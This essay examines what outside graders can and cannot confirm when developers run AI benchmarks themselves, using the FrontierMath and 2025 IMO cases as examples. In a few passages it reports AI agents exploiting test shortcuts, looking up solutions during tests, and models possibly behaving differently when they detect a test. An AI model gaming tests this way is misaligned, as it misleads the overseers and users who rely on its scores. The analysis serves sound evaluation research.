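# Grading AI test results that the developer produced itself

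## What a grade on someone else's test run can establish

Third-party grading of supplied outputs is a way of checking an AI model's test results. The developer runs the model on a set of questions, using its own machines, and gives the answers to an outside person or organisation to mark. Often the grader cannot use the model because the developer has not released it. Mathematicians have marked proofs this way, and research institutes have marked answers to benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to compare models.

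The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three purposes of outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise. Grading outputs that the developer supplied mainly serves the first. How much it confirms depends on how the score was produced, and grading is only one step in that process.

### How a score is made

Official guides divide the work of testing in slightly different ways. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, has three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a group of government AI institutes, divides the work more finely. For a grader's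 purposes, there are eight steps.

Someone chooses the questions, either from a public benchmark or from a held-out set that the developer has never had. The developer chooses a checkpoint, one saved version of the model, which may differ from the version it later sells under the same name. It also builds a scaffold, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools, memory and limits. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this layer the harness. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, use "harness" only for the infrastructure that hosts the test and handles the grading, but they concede that the boundaries are blurry in practice.

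The next factor is the budget, which sets how long the model may work, how much text it may produce and how many attempts it gets. Elicitation is the effort to find the prompts, tools and budget that bring out a model's abilities. Evaluators should do this tuning on questions that don't count toward the score, and the International Network calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

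The model then does a run, which is one complete pass through the questions. The run's transcript is the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. Afterwards, someone selects what to submit. If the model made only one attempt at each question, there is nothing to select, and the share of questions solved is called pass@1. With N attempts per question, the developer can also report pass@N, the share solved at least once, which is usually higher. The submission is then graded using an answer key, automatic tests or expert reading, and the report is written last.

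Running a benchmark involves many small choices. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, found that four widely used code libraries each worded the instructions differently for GPQA-Diamond, a plain multiple-choice test of 198 questions. When Epoch AI varied the wording and settings for one model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on such a short test. The scaffold, the software that runs the model, matters much more on tests where the model uses tools. The set of questions can also vary. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble.

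Of these eight steps, someone who grades supplied outputs controls the grading and their own report of the grade. If they also wrote the questions, they control that step too. The developer controls every step between writing the questions and grading the answers. The International Network distinguishes generating outputs from evaluating them, and the developer hands over the answers between those two stages.

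### Two claims and the premises between them

A competent grader has everything needed to establish that *these answers are correct*, but doing so still takes care. Answer keys contain errors, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that brittle matching rules or an inconsistent AI judge can produce a misleading mark even for clear-cut work.

The claim in a headline is usually different: *this model scores S under conditions C*. Inferring that claim from the correct answers requires five premises.

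1. The named model, at the named checkpoint, produced the answers.
2. Nobody helped it with hints, corrections or finished pieces of work.
3. The score counts every attempt, including the runs that went badly.
4. The model had not met the questions or their solutions, in training or by looking them up during the test.
5. The scaffold, budget and settings were the ones that the developer states.

Grading an answer establishes almost nothing about its provenance, meaning which model wrote it, with what help, after how many attempts, and who chose it. This hardly matters for some purposes, since a correct proof of an open conjecture advances mathematics whoever wrote it. But a customer choosing between models, or a regulator deciding whether one is dangerous, needs to know about the model itself, so provenance matters to them.

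Even if all five premises hold, S applies only to C. OpenAI recommends that when a model is still improving as its budget grows, evaluators describe the score as performance under that budget, not as a ceiling. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where the developer may benefit commercially from a low score. A weak scaffold would produce a low score, and if the developer described the scaffold honestly, all five premises would still hold.

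### Sixty correct out of a hundred

Suppose a grader receives 100 answers, marks them without error and finds 60 correct. The developer reports that its newly released model scores 60% on a single attempt. Each of the hypothetical histories below would produce the same 100 marks.

| What happened at the developer | What the released model would score, unaided, in one attempt at new questions | Evidence that would tell |
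|---|---|---|
| The released model answered each question once and the developer sent everything | About 60% | Complete logs of the run; a rerun that lands near 60% |
| The model made many attempts at each question, and staff with the answer key sent a correct one wherever they found one | 35% | Server records of every run started; a rerun with one attempt per question |
| The training data contained 30 of the questions with their solutions; the model got those 30 right, and 30 of the other 70 | About 43% | Fresh questions of equal difficulty; a search of the training data |
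| An engineer pointed out the mistakes in 15 wrong answers, and the model then corrected them | 45% | Unedited transcripts with every message to the model; a supervised rerun |
| A larger, unreleased checkpoint wrote the answers on ten times the stated budget | 50% | Version identifiers and usage counts in the logs; a rerun on the released model |

A rerun helps in most of these cases, but if the grader repeats the same 100 questions, the model with the leaked solutions will score about 60% again. Chance also affects the scores. With 100 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. If a rerun on 100 fresh questions gave 50%, the gap would be roughly 1.4 standard errors of the difference, which is too small to establish wrongdoing. A score of 35% on the rerun would be hard to explain by chance.

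None of this shows that developers often report false scores, and some evidence suggests they don't. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own controlled runs for leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most scores matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from a short test and from models that Epoch AI could run itself. Developers have less reason to fear being contradicted about a model that nobody else can use.

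Missing information is a more common problem. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one detail needed to run the test again. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers had filled in none. The premise about stated conditions therefore often fails because the developer has not stated them.

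### What each degree of access lets a grader check

An outsider who has **the score alone** cannot check any of the premises or even mark the answers. They can only compare the score with results other people have reported, and Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in their collection. A company's assurance is about as hard to check. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) mention in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that OpenAI attested to METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation put OpenAI on record but did not let METR inspect those results.

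A grader who has only the answers can establish whether they are correct, and perhaps notice something odd, such as a solution that reproduces a misprint from the official key. Testing laboratories have long worked within a similar limit. Under the policy on deviating samples from UKAS (2024), the British accreditation service, a laboratory is not responsible for verifying how a customer took a sample. If it sees signs of a problem, however, it must contact the customer, and if the customer still wants the test, the report must carry a disclaimer that the result may be unreliable. Graders of AI answers could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

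**Transcripts** can help a grader judge whether the model had help, whether it looked things up, and what conditions it ran under. Kirgis and colleagues stress that two runs can reach identical outputs in very different ways. They collect cases of agents that found solutions to security puzzles in online blogs or read the future state of a codebase from its version history. The effect on a score can be large. OpenAI reports that in METR's test of GPT-5.4, the raw successes implied that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

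Nobody can read every transcript, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises sampling from both passes and failures, and closely checking answers that barely passed or that varied widely between attempts. But a grader can only sample from the transcripts the developer provides. These don't include the training data or any runs the developer left out, and the grader may not be able to tell whether a transcript has been edited.

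**Using the developer's interface**, typically a chat window, lets the grader ask new questions. This directly tests, on a small scale, whether the model can solve problems it has not seen, and answers that arrive in seconds are unlikely to involve human help. However, Charnock and colleagues note that a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and that usage limits may keep evaluators from reaching statistically meaningful results.

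With **programmatic access**, the grader's own software sends the questions, which removes much of that difficulty. The grader can run the full set, count every attempt and keep the scaffold and budget fixed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor must at least be able to query the system, because this yields concrete evidence about that particular system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the same minimum and prefers that evaluators can also adjust settings such as reasoning effort.

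The 2024 paper also claims that results obtained by querying a system are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice, which seems too strong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, and that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The grader also still relies on the developer to say which checkpoint is answering. Querying lets the grader produce a new score, which may make the old one seem plausible or implausible, but it cannot show how the developer obtained the original 100 answers.

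**Access to weights and staff** is the only kind of access that lets a grader check all five premises. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes "white-box" access, to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal workings, from "outside-the-box" access, to information about how the company developed and deployed it. With the weights, a grader can compare the tested checkpoint with the released one. With the training data, the grader can search for the test questions, and with internal records and the people who ran the test, the grader can look into how many runs there were and what happened to them. Checking the premise that all attempts count still depends on complete records and candid staff.

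### Why graders often get only the answers

Developers have reasons to stop well short of that last degree. The model may be unreleased, and Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its words may be able to work out details of its size and architecture. An evaluator with a version stripped of its safeguards could misuse it, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, had about a week, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised rooms, all routine in other industries, could contain most of these risks. They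 may well be right, but *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that the developer usually decides how much access to give.

Graders also withhold test material. If questions and solutions reach a developer, they may end up in training data, which would make later scores on them meaningless. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other companies hosting the same model, so evaluators with private questions may prefer to avoid it. An unreleased model usually has no other host. Some test material is also hazardous in itself. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours maximum transparency by default but, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks.

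One solution is to have the developer submit its model to whoever holds the questions. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a US government programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, beginning with image analysis. If the developer is unwilling to submit the model, the grader can send the questions without the solutions, let the developer run them, and grade the answers. This keeps the solutions secret but reveals the questions, and the grader has to trust the developer's account of how it produced the answers.

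## ChatGPT agent on FrontierMath: OpenAI ran the test, Epoch AI graded it

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks using a web browser and a command line, and announced that it had solved 27.4% of the problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath, graded the answers. Epoch AI later published how many problems the system solved in one attempt, in two, and so on up to 16, which lets readers calculate how much a developer could gain by choosing what to submit. OpenAI's other ties to FrontierMath complicate the case, because it had paid for the benchmark and held most of the solutions.

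### The benchmark

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of original, unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer, often a large integer or a symbolic expression, that a script can check. Reviewers looked for problems that a model could guess, and the target was less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

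This design suits a grader who receives answers from elsewhere, because marking takes no judgement and luck plays little part. But a correct number doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning the problem's author wanted to test. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the hardest problems, said the solutions from OpenAI's later models were valid, but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

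By mid-2025 FrontierMath had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 in Tier 4, which are at research level. Epoch AI published 12 as samples and kept the rest private, 290 from Tiers 1–3 and 48 from Tier 4. When the benchmark appeared, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% on Tier 4 for its GPT-6 Astra model, so the 2025 scores are no longer a good measure of what AI can do, but they are still useful for studying how grading works.

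### What each organisation did

A footnote to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the test was run. OpenAI ran the model and Epoch AI graded the results. The model had a browser and a terminal, could use up to 128,000 tokens (fragments of words) per answer, and attempted every question 16 times. The 27.4% score is the average over those attempts on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes the test in a single line, which lists 16 runs "conducted by OpenAI and graded by Epoch".

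The footnote gives more detail than most developers provide, but everything in it apart from the grading rests on OpenAI's word. Epoch AI doesn't say in its article whether OpenAI also handed over transcripts. In the same article, Epoch AI discloses that it ran another OpenAI model, GPT-5, 32 times with "medium" reasoning instead of the intended "high" because of a bug in its own software. If OpenAI had made a similar mistake with ChatGPT agent, Epoch AI couldn't have detected it from the answers.

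The launch page also reported that ChatGPT agent beat two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, by a wide margin. Epoch AI had run those two without a browser or terminal, and with a limit of 100,000 tokens. The models therefore differed in their tools, their token limits and who had tried to get the best results from them. All of this is in the footnote, but a reader who sees only the chart would attribute the whole gap to the model.

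Later that year, Epoch AI ran a test of a Google model itself. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes how four of its staff typed all 350 problems into Google's app over several days because there was no programmatic access to the model. They saved each response and took a screenshot to show that the right mode was on, and a colleague checked the screenshots. Although Google commissioned the work, Epoch AI knew where every answer had come from.

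### Fourteen problems that no other model had solved

Epoch AI pooled the ChatGPT agent results with 111 other runs from various models and developers. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once. ChatGPT agent solved 142 of them, including 14 that no other model solved. No other group of runs had more than seven problems that it alone solved, and the 32 runs of GPT-5 had one.

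Epoch AI attributes the difference to web search, because ChatGPT agent was the only model in the pool that had it. The answers to FrontierMath problems can't simply be looked up, but some problems require adapting an obscure result, which a model is more likely to find if it can search. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, later solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* treats searching as fair, since the problems are unpublished and a human mathematician would also read papers.

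The explanation is plausible, but ChatGPT agent was not the only model in the pool with web search. According to Epoch AI's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google's app gave that model web search too. Deep Think contributed only one run, which solved two problems that nothing else had solved, but one run could hardly have solved as many different problems as 16. ChatGPT agent also differed from the rest of the pool in other ways, including its scaffold and being run by OpenAI. Running the same model with search switched off would separate the effect of search from these other differences, but Epoch AI could not do that with only the answers.

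### How much a developer could gain by choosing

The table compares Epoch AI's count of problems solved at least once with the prediction of a common formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N. The formula gives the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. Here p is 27.4%.

| Attempts per question (N) | Problems solved at least once, of 290 | Share solved | Share the formula predicts |
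|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 99 | 34% | 47% |
| 4 | 117 | 40% | 72% |
| 8 | 130 | 45% | 92% |
| 16 | 142 | 49% | 99.4% |

Suppose a developer makes 16 complete runs and submits only the best. The gain depends on how much scores vary between runs. If every problem had the same 27.4% chance of success, a run's score on 290 problems would have a standard deviation of √(0.274 × 0.726 / 290), or 2.6 percentage points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best run would beat the average by about 4.6 points and score about 32%.

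The real gain would be smaller, because problems that the model always or never solves add nothing to the variance. A problem with success rate p contributes p(1 − p), which is also the chance that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds. The average of p(1 − p) over all the problems therefore equals the gain from a second attempt, which Epoch AI puts at 6.9 points. The standard deviation is then √(0.069 / 290), or about 1.5 points, and the best of 16 runs would gain about 2.7 points.

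Choosing the best answer to each question separately would raise the score far more, from 80 problems to 142, a gain of about 21 points. To get that full gain, the developer has to know which answers are correct. OpenAI describes two ways of choosing, both on other tests. "Oracle" selection uses the true scores to pick the best attempt, while the other method picks the answer in which the model expresses most confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, picking the most confident of up to eight attempts raised ChatGPT agent's score only from 41.6 to 44.4. Without an answer key, a developer would probably gain only a small part of the 21 points. OpenAI had the key to 237 of the 290 problems, and using it on those alone would have added about 17 or 18 points if the other 53 were equally hard.

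OpenAI reported the average, so it could have gained very little by selecting its best runs. Epoch AI could not know whether OpenAI had made more than 16 runs, but even if OpenAI had made 32 and sent the better half, the average would have risen by only about 1.2 points. A grader that insists on complete runs and publishes their mean doesn't need to trust the developer much on this point, far less than one that accepts a single answer per question with no record of the others.

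### Why the formula fails

With 16 attempts, the model solved 142 of the 290 problems, whereas the formula predicts 288. The formula is correct for a single problem's success rate, but not for an average across problems. For example, if the model solves one problem half the time and can never solve another, its average success rate is 25%, and the formula predicts that it will solve 99% of the problems after 16 attempts. It will almost certainly solve only the first, which is 50%.

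*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) properly defines pass@N as 1 minus the average of (1 − pᵢ)^N over all problems, where pᵢ is the success rate on problem i. Because (1 − p)^N is convex in p, its average is at least as large as its value at the average p. Any spread in difficulty therefore makes the true pass@N lower than the value predicted from the average p, and the spread on FrontierMath is very wide.

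The hardest problems determine how much a model's score improves over many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies benchmarks on which the overall success rate improves only as a power of the number of attempts, although the chance of failing any single problem shrinks exponentially. It proves that this pattern appears exactly when enough problems have success rates close to zero, distributed in a particular way. On FrontierMath, the improvement may stop altogether. Each doubling of ChatGPT agent's attempts added about one point less than the previous doubling, and Epoch AI extrapolated that further attempts would add perhaps six more points in total. Epoch AI also drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them, though Epoch AI concedes that this experiment can't distinguish a zero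 chance of success from a very small one.

Some of those problems may have been impossible to get right because the answer key was wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues had found errors in about one problem in 20 when they commissioned second reviews, and in October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In June 2026 it released a second version of the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five.

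Not every correction would have changed a mark, and nobody has published a ChatGPT agent score for the new version. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the second version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical abilities, which suggests that models had often lost marks unfairly under the old key. In July 2025, Epoch AI had complete control over only the marking, which was less reliable than anyone knew at the time.

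### Who owned the questions

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented o3 and claimed that it solved 25.2% of the benchmark, when no earlier model had passed 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that a new version of Epoch AI's paper appeared that day with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for them. Most had reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

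In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but a held-out set of 50, which was still in preparation. For those 50, it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI admitted it should have done so systematically.

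The final numbers differ slightly from the footnote on OpenAI's launch page, which gave its access as 237 of the 290 questions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237. The footnote's figure is therefore the number of solutions, and it leaves out the 53 problems for which OpenAI had only the statement. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withholds both for the other 20.

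One worry was that OpenAI would train its models on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the two organisations had a verbal agreement against this, and argued that AI companies themselves benefit from tests their models have not seen. A verbal promise is weak protection, though a written one would have been about as hard for Epoch AI to check. A company could also exploit the test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model on the problems and keeping whichever scored best. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but he said this half a year before ChatGPT agent was released.

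The economist Paul Romer criticized the held-out set in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that if OpenAI has the problem statements, it can pay mathematicians to solve them, perhaps the same mathematicians who wrote them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought that the o3 result was probably genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its scores, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model independently. Romer disagreed about the incentive. He argued that fear of exposure restrains scientists but not technology firms, because a firm may need to mislead people only until it has an unbeatable lead.

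Romer is right that withholding 53 solutions would not stop a determined cheat. It does protect against accidents, such as a file of solutions ending up in the training data. To cheat, OpenAI would have to commission solutions to dozens of very hard problems and keep everyone involved quiet. Romer's objection mostly doesn't apply to the 20 Tier 4 problems whose statements Epoch AI also withholds. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. By July 2025 Epoch AI had run o3 itself, though on problems whose statements OpenAI already had.

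### Comparing the problems OpenAI had with those it lacked

A held-out set allows a simple test for leakage. If a model has learned solutions from the developer's copy, it should score higher on the problems in that copy than on equally hard held-out problems.

In January 2026 Epoch AI applied this test to GPT-5.2 Pro, which its staff ran by hand on the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%, against a previous record of 19%. It solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI did not have (50%). Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting".

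That conclusion holds. Leaked solutions could explain at most five of the model's correct answers, because the other ten were to problems that OpenAI did not have. Without those five, the model would still have scored 10 of 48, or 21%, slightly above the old record. The record was therefore not mainly a product of memorised solutions, provided that the held-out problems had stayed secret. However, earlier tests of OpenAI's models had necessarily sent the problem statements, though not the solutions, through OpenAI's servers.

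This result doesn't rule out a small leak. The model did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what a leak would produce, but the gap is surprisingly large. If the 15 solved problems had fallen at random among the 48, ten or more would have been in the held-out group only about 2% of the time. The gap may still be due to chance, but the held-out problems may also be easier. Epoch AI's earlier results for GPT-5 Pro show a similar pattern, with 5 of 20 held-out problems solved over two runs and 3 of the other 28. If the held-out problems are easier, the model might have solved only two or three of OpenAI's 28 problems on its own and the others it solved through a leak, without the scores revealing it. Models from Google or Anthropic could serve as a control, since neither company has the solutions to either group. If their models also did much better on the held-out problems, a difference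 in difficulty would be the likelier explanation.

Tiers 1–3 offer a fairer comparison, because Besiroglu and colleagues state that the solutions withheld there were chosen at random. On these tiers, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. A leak would produce a gap in this direction, but Epoch AI notes that the gap isn't statistically significant. The smaller group has 53 problems, so the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, and the data are consistent with both no advantage and an advantage of 20 points.

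Epoch AI has not published this comparison for ChatGPT agent, though it said in general terms in its report on Deep Think that it had seen no statistically significant differences of this kind for OpenAI's models. The 14 problems that only ChatGPT agent had solved would be too few to test separately, because even without a leak, all 14 would fall among OpenAI's 237 about one time in 18. The full set of answers would be more informative, and could reveal misuse of the key other than training on it. If someone at OpenAI had used the key to pick the best of 16 answers to each question, the submission would have scored about 49% on the 237 problems and 27% on the other 53, a gap of roughly three standard errors. A grader who withholds part of the key can detect that kind of selection without access to the model.

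## The International Mathematical Olympiad: official graders and graders hired by the company

A FrontierMath answer is a number or an expression that a script can mark. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, requires proofs, so someone has to read each one and judge whether it is valid. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. The contest's own graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its own. The companies then argued about the marking, although the bigger unknown was how either model had produced its proofs.

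### How coordinators mark a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025) specify two papers of three problems each. Contestants have four and a half hours for each paper and can earn up to seven points for each problem. The leaders of the national teams form the Jury, which picks the problems from a secret shortlist. The official graders, called coordinators, draw up a marking scheme listing the points for partial progress on each problem, and the Jury approves it before the contest.

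Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025 who blogs as vEnhance, describes the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The coordinators first solve the problem themselves. They then have to guess what students will write, because they see no scripts until the exam is over. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, they proved that every optimal strategy follows one pattern, which made the marking scheme much easier to plan. For Problem 3 in 2025, though, they spent a long time arguing about a deduction that, as far as he knows, no student made, and the scheme didn't cover several mistakes that students did make.

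After the exam, the leader and deputy leader of each team mark their own students' scripts, and the coordinators mark them separately. Two coordinators then meet the leader, who makes the best honest case for the student, and they agree on a score and sign it. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. The 2025 marking scheme was harsh, and vEnhance several times had to call the problem captain over to assure a leader that it was that strict.

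Students' scores are also credible because invigilators watch the contestants, who may bring only writing and drawing instruments, and the Jury must approve the chief invigilator's report on how the exams went. Coordinators therefore grade scripts that students are known to have written unaided. For the AI models, the olympiad supplied at most coordinators to grade the answers, and no invigilators to check how they were produced.

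### Two scores of 35

Luong and Lockhart (2025) give Google's account in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced his company's result on social media, and *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces much of what Wei and his colleagues wrote.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
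|---|---|---|
| Graders | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists of OpenAI's choosing |
| Standard | The criteria for students' scripts, according to Google | Separate marking of each proof, then unanimous agreement |
| Result | Problems 1–5 solved, Problem 6 not | The same |
| Proofs | Published | Published |
| Time and tools, on the company's word | Within the contest's time limit; no tools or internet | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; no tools or internet |
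| Announcement | 21 July | 19 July |

OpenAI had stayed out of the official process. In a blog post by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Noam Brown explains that the IMO had invited the company to a version using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, about two months before the contest. OpenAI was working on mathematics in natural language and declined. Brown said that nobody had offered it a natural-language version.

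The companies also disagreed about how long they had been asked to wait before announcing their results. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the IMO Board had asked companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results. According to Brown, a board member had asked OpenAI to wait only until after the award ceremony, and OpenAI did.

### Did the missing marking scheme matter?

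Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that OpenAI's graders had not followed the olympiad's official guidelines. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, reports the argument that nobody could verify the claim to a medal without those guidelines. Luong also pointed out, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*, that a single lost point would change the medal. OpenAI's defence relied on its three graders and the proofs, which it had put online.

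Luong was right that 35 points left no margin, but a marking scheme mainly determines how many points a proof loses for a gap. A complete and correct proof earns seven points under any reasonable scheme. OpenAI claimed five complete proofs and nothing for the sixth problem, so the absence of the scheme matters only if one of the five has a gap that the medallists missed or forgave. Luong doesn't identify such a gap in the objection Jackson reports, and any mathematician could check the proofs for one.

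The choice of graders is a better reason for caution. OpenAI picked them, and when Wei wrote that they "independently graded" the proofs, he may have meant only that they worked separately from one another. A company that chooses its own graders can also keep quiet about a disappointing mark. Publishing the proofs means readers no longer have to rely on the graders, but it doesn't prevent a company from withholding bad results.

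Google's grading may have been less official than it sounded. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by an Australian volunteer who helped to set and grade that year's contest, describes a dinner after the closing ceremony at which employees of an AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions. The volunteer writes that claims that solutions were "officially graded" are "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from marking through officially endorsed channels. The post doesn't name the company, which may also have had solutions graded elsewhere.

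IMO president Gregor Dolinar, however, publicly confirmed Google's 35 points and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. Both accounts can be true, since Dolinar vouched for the score and the volunteer disputes that the marking followed the olympiad's normal procedure. The marking could hardly have followed that procedure in full, because the regulations don't mention AI entries and a model has no team leader to argue its case. In IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025), from a committee meeting of the informatics olympiad, one member cites as a warning the "immense backlash" at the IMO, mainly over a lack of transparency and advance notice.

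In both cases, people with olympiad experience read the proofs outside the usual process. Google had the advantage that the IMO's president, who had no product to sell, publicly endorsed its result.

### What neither set of graders could certify

Dolinar qualified his confirmation by cautioning that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether humans had been involved, according to an AFP report in the Himalaya Times (2025). In the same report, the IMO described the companies as having "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems. Dolinar's statement, as quoted in The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025), adds that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or confirm that the results were reproducible.

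This applies to Google as much as to OpenAI, though The Sizzle presented it as a rebuke to OpenAI. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge at the end of their announcement that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct, but that its review did not extend to validating "our system, processes, or underlying model". The official graders of Google's answers and the medallists who graded OpenAI's therefore each established only that five proofs are correct.

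The contest's regulations give some protection against leaked questions because they require new problems and keep them secret until the contest has finished. A model trained before then can't have learned the solutions. However, readers have to rely on the companies' statements about when training stopped and their claim that the models had no internet access.

The contents of the prompts are less clear. Luong and Lockhart disclose that Google gave Gemini a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added "some general hints and tips" on olympiad problems to its instructions, but they don't print the hints. Advice to check small cases first would help with almost any problem, and a coach might tell a student the same thing. A hint that happened to suit one of the six problems would help Gemini far more, and readers would need the full text to know which kind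 Google used.

It is also unclear how many proofs each model wrote for each one submitted. Google's model used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions and combining them before answering. Luong and Lockhart don't say how many, or whether staff ran the whole system more than once. In the posts that Willison reproduces, OpenAI discloses only that its model thinks for hours. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, notes that AI systems often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. She compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best script, which would probably raise human scores too.

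Riehl's comparison fits a model that chooses among its own drafts. Choosing well is then part of what the system can do, and it mainly requires extra computing. If employees instead ran the system many times and chose the proof, the skill of recognising a correct proof would be theirs. On FrontierMath, a developer would have needed the answer key to gain much by choosing, but Olympiad experts can often tell without a key whether a proof is right. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI, by Wei's account, employs many former contestants. Nothing suggests that either company selected proofs in this way, but if one had, neither the coordinators nor the medallists could have detected it from the five proofs they graded.

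### How much the conditions can change a score

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medallist, warned against simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, "in the absence of a controlled test methodology". He meant a method that the competing teams had not chosen themselves.

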